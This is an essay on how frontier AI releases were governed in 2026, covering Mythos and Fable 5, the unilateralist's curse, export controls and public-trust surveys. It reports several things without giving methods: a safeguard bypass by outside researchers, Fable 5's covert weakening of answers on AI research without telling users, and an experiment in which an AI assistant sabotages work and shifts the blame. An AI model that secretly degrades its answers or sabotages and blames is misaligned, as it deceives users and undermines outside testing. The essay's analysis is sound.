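One argument for Anthropic's sincerity is that withholding the model was expensive. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) put the lost revenue in the billions. A company that gives up so much probably believes its own warning, or at least expects something valuable in return. The argument has weakened since April, because Anthropic postponed the public sale by only nine weeks and then charged a high price. Giving partners free use also introduced future customers to the product.

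Another question is whether Anthropic needed so much publicity. Div Garg, an AI researcher at Stanford, told Mashable that limiting access was right, but conceded that the company might not have needed a public announcement. It could have approached the software makers privately. But silence would have been difficult after the leak, and organisations outside the programme needed to know that attacks might soon become easier. On 8 June, the day before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic gave a news outlet first access to research showing that Mythos could turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits within hours, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported. Defenders could use that information, but they needed it less than the earlier warning, and the timing also suited the launch.

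### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A company that wants people to act on a warning should make it easy to check, while an advertiser only needs them to remember it. Several kinds of evidence can therefore help outsiders decide how much weight to give a warning:

- Independent tests, by people who are free to publish bad results. AISI's tests met this standard, though most independent researchers had no access.
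- Complete counts, including false alarms and what older tools find at the same cost. Anthropic published the false alarms in May. A fair comparison of cost is still missing from the public evidence that Epoch AI collected.
- A stated condition for lifting the restriction. Anthropic said that it needed better safeguards, but not what test they had to pass, so nobody outside could tell whether Fable 5 had met the condition or Anthropic had relaxed it.
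- Predictions that could prove wrong. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. OpenAI reached that point with Astra by September, but one company isn't many, and the rest of the prediction can be checked by June 2027.

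## Who should decide whether a model is released?

Anthropic largely decided for itself when to withhold Mythos and when to sell a public version. Other companies building similar models will each face the same choice. Even if they are all careful and mean well, letting each one decide separately makes a harmful release more likely, because only one of them has to release its model for the harm to occur.

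### The unilateralist's curse

When anyone in a group can act alone, the person who acts is usually the one who most underestimates the danger. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

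Suppose that n developers could each release a model that would do more harm than good, and that each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore about 65 per cent.

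Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Compared with independent decisions, this lowers the chance that at least one of them will release a model that should be held back. If ten developers each had a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake and always reached the same decision, the chance that at least one would release the model would also be 10 per cent. Competition raises this chance, because a developer that expects a rival to release a similar model has less reason to hold back. If competition raised each developer's chance of a mistake to 20 per cent, and they decided independently, at least one would release the model 89 per cent of the time.

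The unilateralist's curse is worst when many people can act and nobody can undo the result, as with open weights. Someone who shared Vice's report on GPT-4chan in an online forum suggested the model as a case study, and was surprised that nobody had deployed one like it sooner. If 1,000 people could have built it from the free materials, and each independently had a 0.3 per cent chance of doing so, there was a 95 per cent chance that at least one would. The case doesn't fit perfectly, because Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had in mind people who want the same thing and disagree about the consequences, and Kilcher may have wanted something different from his critics.

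Requiring every developer to agree creates the opposite danger, because one overcautious developer could block a useful model. The table compares three rules for ten developers who each independently have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any given model, harmful or useful.

| Rule (illustrative) | Chance that a harmful model comes out | Chance that a useful model stays unreleased |
|---|---|---|
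| Any one developer can release it | 65% | Almost zero |
| At least six of the ten must agree | About 0.01% | About 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 65% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise people in this position to defer to the group, for example by following the majority. Majority rule does very well in the table, but mostly because the ten make mistakes independently. If they share blind spots, ten votes are little better than one. Companies would also have an obvious motive to vote against a rival's product. In practice, the choice is between leaving the decision to each developer and sharing it with researchers, hosting platforms or governments.

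### Developers

A developer knows its model best, can change its mind quickly, and loses customers if a release goes badly. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can make this decision well. Leaving decisions to developers also limits the damage from excessive caution, since a regulator's mistake can hold up every model instead of just one.

In 2022, Liang and colleagues nevertheless saw a problem with each developer setting its release policy alone. One developer could do serious harm with a single unsafe release, and developers working separately would each have to discover the same dangers. They also argued that commercial pressure to move fast leads companies to spend too little on responsible development. A company that slows down by itself loses business, so companies need a way to slow down together.

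Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, make a similar argument about who gets early access to models that can find software flaws. They compare this decision with how security researchers came to report such flaws. At first, researchers sometimes published a flaw immediately, and software makers sometimes denied that it existed. Gradually the two sides settled on a procedure in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and the maker gets time to repair it before the public learns of it. Standards bodies later wrote this procedure down.

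The Comcast group thinks private selection leaves gaps, because no AI company knows all the software that power grids and telephone networks depend on. Firms that don't get access also can't tell whether the developer thought them unimportant or just had better relations with their competitors. The group wants public rules that answer five questions:

- Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
- What must participants do in return, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn?
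- In what order do organisations get access?
- Who coordinates the process?
- Who writes the rules on misuse and enforces them?

Comcast runs the kind of network that such rules would favour, so its employees have an interest in this. But small banks made much the same complaint about Mythos, and developers could answer all five questions without a new licensing law. The comparison with software flaws is less helpful for deciding when to open a model to the public. The owner of flawed software can repair it, after which publishing the flaw does little harm, but no single repair makes a model that finds flaws safe to release.

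### The research community

Liang and colleagues proposed a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. It would work in five steps:

1. A developer announces which model is available and what research on it would be most useful.
2. A researcher sends in a short proposal that explains the goal, the kind of access needed and how to handle any ethical and security risks.
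3. At least three board members review it, including the developer. They can question the researcher and negotiate over the kind of access, and the board then recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal.
4. The developer makes the final decision. It can depart from the recommendation, but the wider community will know that it did.
5. If the developer approves the proposal, it gives the researcher access.

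The board would begin with decisions about particular researchers, models and kinds of access, which are easier to argue about than a general rule for what is safe to release. Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from many such decisions. They also thought choosing the board's members would be delicate, because the public wouldn't trust a board full of developers, but developers might ignore one that excluded them.

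The proposal would have weakened the curse by making developers listen to others before acting. But it relied on volunteers, and the developers most eager to release a model have the least reason to volunteer. It also covered only access for research. Such a board would have had no say over Kilcher or any commercial product. Leading companies didn't adopt this way of making release decisions. Four years later, Anthropic still chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself.

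Without a board, researchers can still criticize a release, as they did in the letter condemning GPT-4chan. Whether this deters someone depends on what they want. A public rebuke can do serious harm to someone who needs a university post, a grant or co-authors. But a rebuke from famous researchers can bring a YouTuber such as Kilcher more viewers, and someone who uploads models under a pseudonym, as v2ray did, has little reputation to lose.

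The effect of censure is hard to measure because people who decide against a release seldom announce it. Some who read the letter may have quietly dropped similar projects. But censure probably has the least effect on people who release a model to provoke, since they expect outrage and may want it. Critics who want to discourage them could try quieter measures first, such as asking the hosting platform to act, and write an open letter only if those fail.

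### Hosting platforms

A platform can gate a model, block downloads or delete the page without persuading the developer. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, it left the page up and added a section on the model's potential harms. This was better than deleting the page, because people could still read about what Kilcher had made and why the company objected.

However, platforms usually act late. Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT only after Mithril had gone public. It has also treated similar models differently. It blocked GPT-4chan indefinitely but later hosted v2ray's 4chan models, possibly because fewer people complained about them. If so, this would give developers a bad incentive to avoid publicity rather than explain their models openly.

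A platform can't fully cut off access to a model once copies exist elsewhere, as happened with GPT-4chan. Blocking a popular page still stops curious people who won't search for a copy, but it does little to stop a determined harasser, who needs only one. A platform can prevent more harm by checking a risky model before publishing it, as Hugging Face could have done when Kilcher told it about GPT-4chan weeks in advance.

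### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

Governments, unlike researchers and platforms, can force a company to stop a release. In the United States, the Trump administration had mostly avoided doing so. In May 2026 it became more involved in companies' release decisions by signing agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. But Trump cancelled a ceremony on 21 May for an executive order on the subject because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else.

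On 2 June, Trump signed a new version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before its first limited release to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a compulsory licence for releasing AI models.

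Anthropic needed a licence from 12 June, when it received a letter from the Commerce Department three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the department told it to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

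The department relied on export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they send sensitive technology abroad or share it with foreigners inside the country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known case of the US government using them against a particular frontier model. The June order on voluntary review did not prevent this, because its clause about licences applies only to the section containing it and does not affect older laws.

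Those older laws may not cover remote use of a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export, though in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

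### Whether the shutdown was justified

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

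Anthropic had a lot to lose and ran these tests itself, but it was right to test what the bypass added to what people could already do. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore had only Anthropic's test results and nothing to compare them with.

Anthropic also objected to the standard. It argued that no developer can make a model that nobody will ever trick, so if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release anything new. But in the same statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

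Many security researchers agreed. In a letter on 14 June, more than 100 experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders obey such rules while attackers don't. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies but wanted a more transparent process.

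The government also had reasons to intervene. A company that has just launched its most important product is badly placed to judge whether a newly discovered weakness is serious. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If the bypass had given users access to everything Mythos could do, a powerful hacking tool would have stayed publicly available while the two sides argued. Mayer Brown, despite its doubts about the law, thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

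A government can reasonably have an emergency power to stop a release, but the administration used that power badly in its June order. It didn't publish a standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify an order, and it chose a tool that restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Canada lost access.

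The lack of a standard also made the government's motives harder to judge. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Nothing here shows that the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic, but a published test that applied to every company would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

### How the controls ended

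On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners (more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove), but he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

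The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic made four commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them
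- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic announced these as its own commitments, and some continued earlier work, so outsiders can't tell which ones the government had demanded. The most useful result may be a scoring system for bypasses that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have argued about a score instead of about whether to trust each other.

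### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Quartz (2026) reported that the first group had 20 partners.

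OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (Sol is the largest version of the model) that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI agreed this time because it thought cooperating was the best way to release the model widely within weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

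A source told Axios that the government had approved OpenAI's release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. The official was formally right, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But the same government had taken a rival's best models off the market two weeks before the preview began, so OpenAI had reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

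The delay did little harm. The public waited 13 days, and the government got time to test a strong model while few people had it, which is how staged release is supposed to work. But nobody outside the talks knew which tests GPT-5.6 had to pass, or why one customer got access before another. The government had taken over the private selection that critics disliked in Project Glasswing without making it more open.

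### The rules in December 2026

In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. Sources briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that the government gets 30 days to review a model before release. During that time the company limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. These precautions also guard against harm from a model that is still inside the company.

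The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is responsible. If any one of them can delay a release, the process has the same weakness as a unanimity rule. The 30-day limit is a sensible protection against this if officials keep to it.

The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies and had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the framework's definitions, deadlines and grounds for objection. Critics have warned that Washington may be quietly deciding which companies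 get a head start (Nolan, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Each company still decides whether to release a model, though the accord adds people inside the company who can object.

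As of early December 2026, American developers must follow the disclosure laws in force, but no general rule requires them to get permission before a release. The government can ask for a delay under a framework that isn't public. It may also be able to impose a delay through export controls, since lifting the June order didn't settle whether the department had the authority to issue it.

The August framework also leaves out open-weight models. If the aim is to prevent mistakes that nobody can correct, these models need review more than closed ones do. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline worldwide on the evening it received the order, but no developer could withdraw weights that people had already downloaded. An American review wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it couldn't remove the unilateralist's curse by itself, but it could still catch an American developer's mistake before the weights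 were released.

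## What releases do to trust between developers, researchers and the public

In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, officials and Anthropic each had to decide how much to believe the other. Most people who deal with a new model face a similar decision, because they can't check everything its developer tells them. Their experience of earlier releases affects how much they believe.

The evidence on trust is uneven. Researchers' reactions to releases are public, but they come only from people who chose to speak. The best evidence on how researchers treat one another comes from a single well-documented quarrel, over GPT-4chan. Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans about AI companies, and psychologists have run experiments, but few studies isolate the effect of one release.

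### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some questions about AI research without telling users. The restriction covered work on building the most advanced language models, such as designing the computer systems that train them.

Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Fable 5's 319-page system card within hours of the launch. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or using a lightly fine-tuned version. Users who made these requests got no notice, and the answer still came from Fable 5. Users did see a notice when Fable 5's filters passed a request about hacking or biology to Opus 4.8.

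Anthropic said in the system card that it didn't want to speed up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the filters would stop those most willing to break the terms.

The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly a third of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI models tend to be heavy users. Still, if the people affected had been able to recognise the bad answers, they would have noticed far more than three in 10,000.

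A hidden limit does more damage than a refusal, because a user who doesn't realize an answer is subtly worse may waste days on it or abandon a good idea instead of using another tool. Hidden limits also make outside tests inaccurate. A researcher who measured how well Fable 5 could do AI research would have tested the weakened version and underestimated the model's ability, which could be dangerous in this area.

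### The backlash and the reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the hidden limits angered researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Critics of Mythos had already accused Anthropic of using safety as publicity, and the limits gave them a new reason to doubt its motives.

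Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. This was a strong objection to the policy's stated reason, because if faster AI development is dangerous, the leading company's own work is part of the danger. Anthropic could answer that it trusted its own safeguards more than its rivals', but rivals had no reason to take its word for that.

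Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the model would get worse at the AI part of research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. That was probably an exaggeration, since Anthropic aimed the filters at tasks such as designing AI chips and said they should not affect most AI research. But a cancer researcher could not confirm this while the limits were invisible.

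Some critics objected only to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate commercial and safety reasons to keep others from using the model to build rivals, but called hiding the limits a serious mistake. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Under the new policy, Fable 5 visibly hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API get a reason for any refusal. Anthropic said it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and launch sooner. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, so they have to be robust. It warned that the visible safeguards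 might block more harmless requests at first.

The episode is good evidence that disclosure lets outsiders correct a company. Ball's word "secret" was only partly right, because Anthropic had published the policy, though where few users would see it. If the company had left the paragraph out, the limits might have lasted for months. But other companies could conclude that Anthropic's mistake was writing the paragraph. Critics can discourage that conclusion by reacting more harshly to limits a company concealed completely than to limits it disclosed badly.

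Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June and listed the change at the front, but it replaced its description of the original safeguards. Anyone who wants to read that description needs a copy such as Willison's. A company that wants people to trust its safety documents should keep the old versions available.

The angry posts don't show how most researchers felt, or whether the apology satisfied them. Finding out would take a survey of researchers before and after the launch.

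### A safe harbour for outside testers

Outside testers also have to trust that a company won't punish them. To find out whether a model gives dangerous instructions, a tester has to ask for some, which can break the company's terms of use. The company might close the tester's account or sue.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a legal and a technical "safe harbour", and hundreds of people signed a letter in support. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith research, provided the researchers protect people's privacy and report flaws responsibly. Under the technical one, it promises not to close their accounts for such research. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

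The proposal would give a criminal posing as a researcher little that an ordinary account doesn't. Vetting reduces the risk of such impersonation, and the promise covers only people who follow the rules, so a company could still act against someone who used a model's answers to attack a bank. It could also keep its filters on during the research.

In 2026, the leading companies gave considerable access to testers they had chosen. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes outside evaluators who tested versions with and without training to avoid harmful answers. Britain's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards, and Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, but Anthropic did most of the evaluations itself. OpenAI's agreements in November were also with a few selected organisations, and independent security researchers got no early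 access to Mythos.

A safe harbour would mainly help people whom no company has invited, and they may also be the most willing to publish unfavourable results. But it would not have solved the problem with Fable 5, because a tester with complete legal protection could still have received weakened answers without knowing it. Companies should therefore also promise to tell testers when a safeguard has changed an answer.

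### Researchers after GPT-4chan

Researchers who criticise a release also take a risk. On 3 June 2022, the day Kilcher published his video, Lauren Oakden-Rayner alerted Hugging Face to the model, and three days later she posted a longer criticism. Kilcher complained publicly that she was ignoring his challenge to name a concrete harm.

By 9 June she had posted a summary of the transphobic and other hateful messages she had received, and described them as the result of speaking out against unethical behaviour in AI. Kilcher condemned the abuse. Kurenkov's account in The Gradient doesn't suggest that Kilcher encouraged it, but someone with a large audience can expose a critic to abuse without meaning to.

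Release norms depend heavily on people who are willing to object, and other researchers could see the abuse that one objector received. It is reasonable to infer that such abuse discourages critics, but this case alone can't show how much, because nobody can count the people who kept quiet as a result.

Kurenkov also worried that Kilcher and many of his fans were likely to ignore the criticism, since they no doubt thought he was being "cancelled". One of Kilcher's defenders hoped that "safety people" wouldn't bully independent researchers into silence. Each side could therefore think the other was trying to silence it.

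Users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine-learning forum were generally positive about the project, while those on LessWrong and Hugging Face were mostly critical. This division already existed, so the reactions don't show that public censure deepened it. Kilcher had criticised AI ethics researchers several times before, and some of his followers were openly hostile to them. He also seems to have listened to the criticism to some extent, since he soon planned to move on to more useful projects.

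Kurenkov recommended writing essays instead of attacking someone on Twitter. An essay has room to concede what the other side got right, and it is harder to turn into a fight between two sets of followers. But an essay also takes longer. Oakden-Rayner's first message was meant to alert a platform that was hosting the model at that moment, and an essay a week later would have been too late.

### What Americans think of AI companies

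The public mostly learns about releases from the news and has no practical way to test companies' claims. Several good surveys have measured how much Americans trust companies with AI.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, explains that polls anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3 per cent did.

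The surveys in the table all use random samples. They come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

| Survey | Adults asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119, 17–23 February 2026 | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use" AI responsibly | 33% had at least some; 59% had not too much or none |
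| Gallup and Bentley | 3,270, 4–11 May 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" |
| Gallup | 1,001, 1–15 June 2026 | Confidence in large technology companies | 20% had a great deal or quite a lot; 38% had some |

The 20 per cent in the last row looks worst only because it leaves out people who answered "some" to Gallup's question. Including them raises the figure to 58 per cent, much higher than in the other two surveys. People may have more confidence in technology companies in general than in what companies do with AI, though the questions differ too much to be sure. None of the three surveys asked only about companies that build AI models. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) did ask about AI companies, which had a net score of −14 for trust to use AI responsibly, compared with −18 for large technology companies and −22 for news organisations.

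In Pew's survey, 67 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in August 2024. So handing release decisions to officials, as some critics of the companies want, wouldn't necessarily reassure the public.

Rising use of a model is also poor evidence that people trust its maker. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reported that voters polled in July in closely contested congressional districts disliked AI companies and their leaders. It also found that many Americans used AI regularly, even for health questions.

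### Whether releases changed these figures

Confidence in companies barely changed between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and February 2026, with 59 per cent of respondents having little or none in both. Between the surveys, Grok generated praise of Hitler and edited photographs to undress people, and several companies released models before publishing their safety documents. These events may have done little to change national opinion, or good experiences with AI may have offset their effect.

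Gallup and Bentley found larger changes in trust. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reported that trust rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in May 2025, but a year later it had fallen to 27 per cent. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent.

Anthropic announced Mythos about a month before the 2026 survey, but the timing doesn't show that Mythos caused the results. The Grok scandals happened in the same year, and the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 to 79 per cent. A young person who can't find work has reason to distrust businesses with AI regardless of how companies release their models.

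Gallup found that confidence in large technology companies fell from 24 to 20 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026. The latest survey included only about 1,000 people, so that change could be chance, but the decline from 32 per cent in 2020 is too large to be chance. Gallup was conducting the latest survey when Anthropic released Fable 5 and when the government forced it offline. The results can't separate any effect of those events from a decline that had been under way for years.

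Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46 per cent viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably in early October, compared with 42 and 51 per cent the month before. The October poll asked about AI in general, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI reassured people by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra three days before polling began.

To isolate a release's effect, researchers could randomly assign people to read about it or about something else, then ask both groups how much they trust the company. They could ask again months later to see whether the effect lasted.

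### One system's misconduct and the reputation of the rest

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether one AI's bad behaviour makes people think worse of other AIs. In their experiment, 720 Americans read about an imaginary office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant downloaded harmful software so that it could blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

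Participants then rated how likely assistants of that type were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. Reading about the bad chatbot raised the average rating for chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93, while reading about the bad human raised the average for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant.

In another experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans:

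| Group rated | After neutral behaviour | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Manoli and colleagues found that one bad AI made people expect worse of AIs in general, but one bad human hardly affected their view of humanity. They suggest this is because people see AIs as similar to one another but know from experience how varied humans are.

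They call this a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly. Participants' opinion of AIs did fall more, but even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, they expected less immoral behaviour from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15). Their opinion of humans may have barely changed because it was already low.

The experiments measured what people thought of the AIs' morals, and the researchers inferred the effect on trust. People's reactions to a short story about an invented assistant also may not last. The researchers' review of earlier work includes a closer test by Longoni and colleagues, who ran 13 experiments with over 3,000 people. When an AI made a mistake in a government welfare programme, people generalised it to other AIs more than they generalised a human's mistake to other humans.

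If real releases have similar effects, a careless company harms its careful competitors. Someone who saw Grok insult Jewish people might expect less of Claude or ChatGPT. Careful developers would then have a commercial reason to criticise bad releases and support common standards. But the researchers asked participants about AI systems, not the companies behind them. Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed the firm that used a service robot more than the robot. So people who blame xAI for Grok's behaviour may not think worse of Anthropic.

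### Disclosure and false alarms

Admitting a model's faults should make a company more believable in the long run, but it can reduce trust at first. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI for a task, and less still when somebody else exposed it. Disclosing AI use is different from disclosing that a model is dangerous, so these results only suggest what might happen to a company that publishes a frank system card. They fit the reaction to Fable 5, in which outsiders drew attention to something the company had mentioned quietly.

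Warnings can also become less persuasive if earlier ones turned out to be wrong. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous and a company warns the public about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. If it also warns about 10 per cent of the harmless ones, a model with a warning has a 69 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it warns about half of the harmless ones, the chance falls to 31 per cent, and it is reasonable for people to take its warnings less seriously.

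Evidence from weather forecasting suggests that false alarms matter. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. The obvious explanation is that people there had learned to ignore the warnings.

AI warnings are harder to judge than tornado warnings, because everyone can see whether a tornado came. If a company restricts a model and no misuse follows, as with GPT-2, that doesn't prove the warning was false, since the restriction may have prevented the misuse. People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm may discount later warnings for a bad reason.

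Polls so far show little sign that Americans have stopped worrying about AI. In February 2026, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after Mythos and many further warnings, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Roser, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But people can worry about AI in general while ignoring a particular company's warning, and these polls didn't measure how people respond to such warnings.

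### Why more trust isn't always better

More public trust in companies is not always better, although companies often talk as if it were. Fifty-nine per cent of Americans have little confidence in companies, and whether they are wrong depends on how the companies behave. If a company's safety claims are usually true, people who distrust it may ignore a real warning and leave their software unrepaired. But people who trust a company whose claims are often false will rely on a product that can hurt them.

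A company can also become more trusted without becoming more reliable, for example by advertising or by hiding its failures. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5's limits out of the system card, researchers would probably have trusted the company more that week, and they would have been wrong to. The visible notice is better because users can see for themselves when the limits apply.

Ideally, people would trust reliable companies more than unreliable ones. Surveys that ask about "companies" or "businesses" as a group can't show whether they do. It would be more useful to ask about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI by name, and compare the answers with how often each company's claims proved true.
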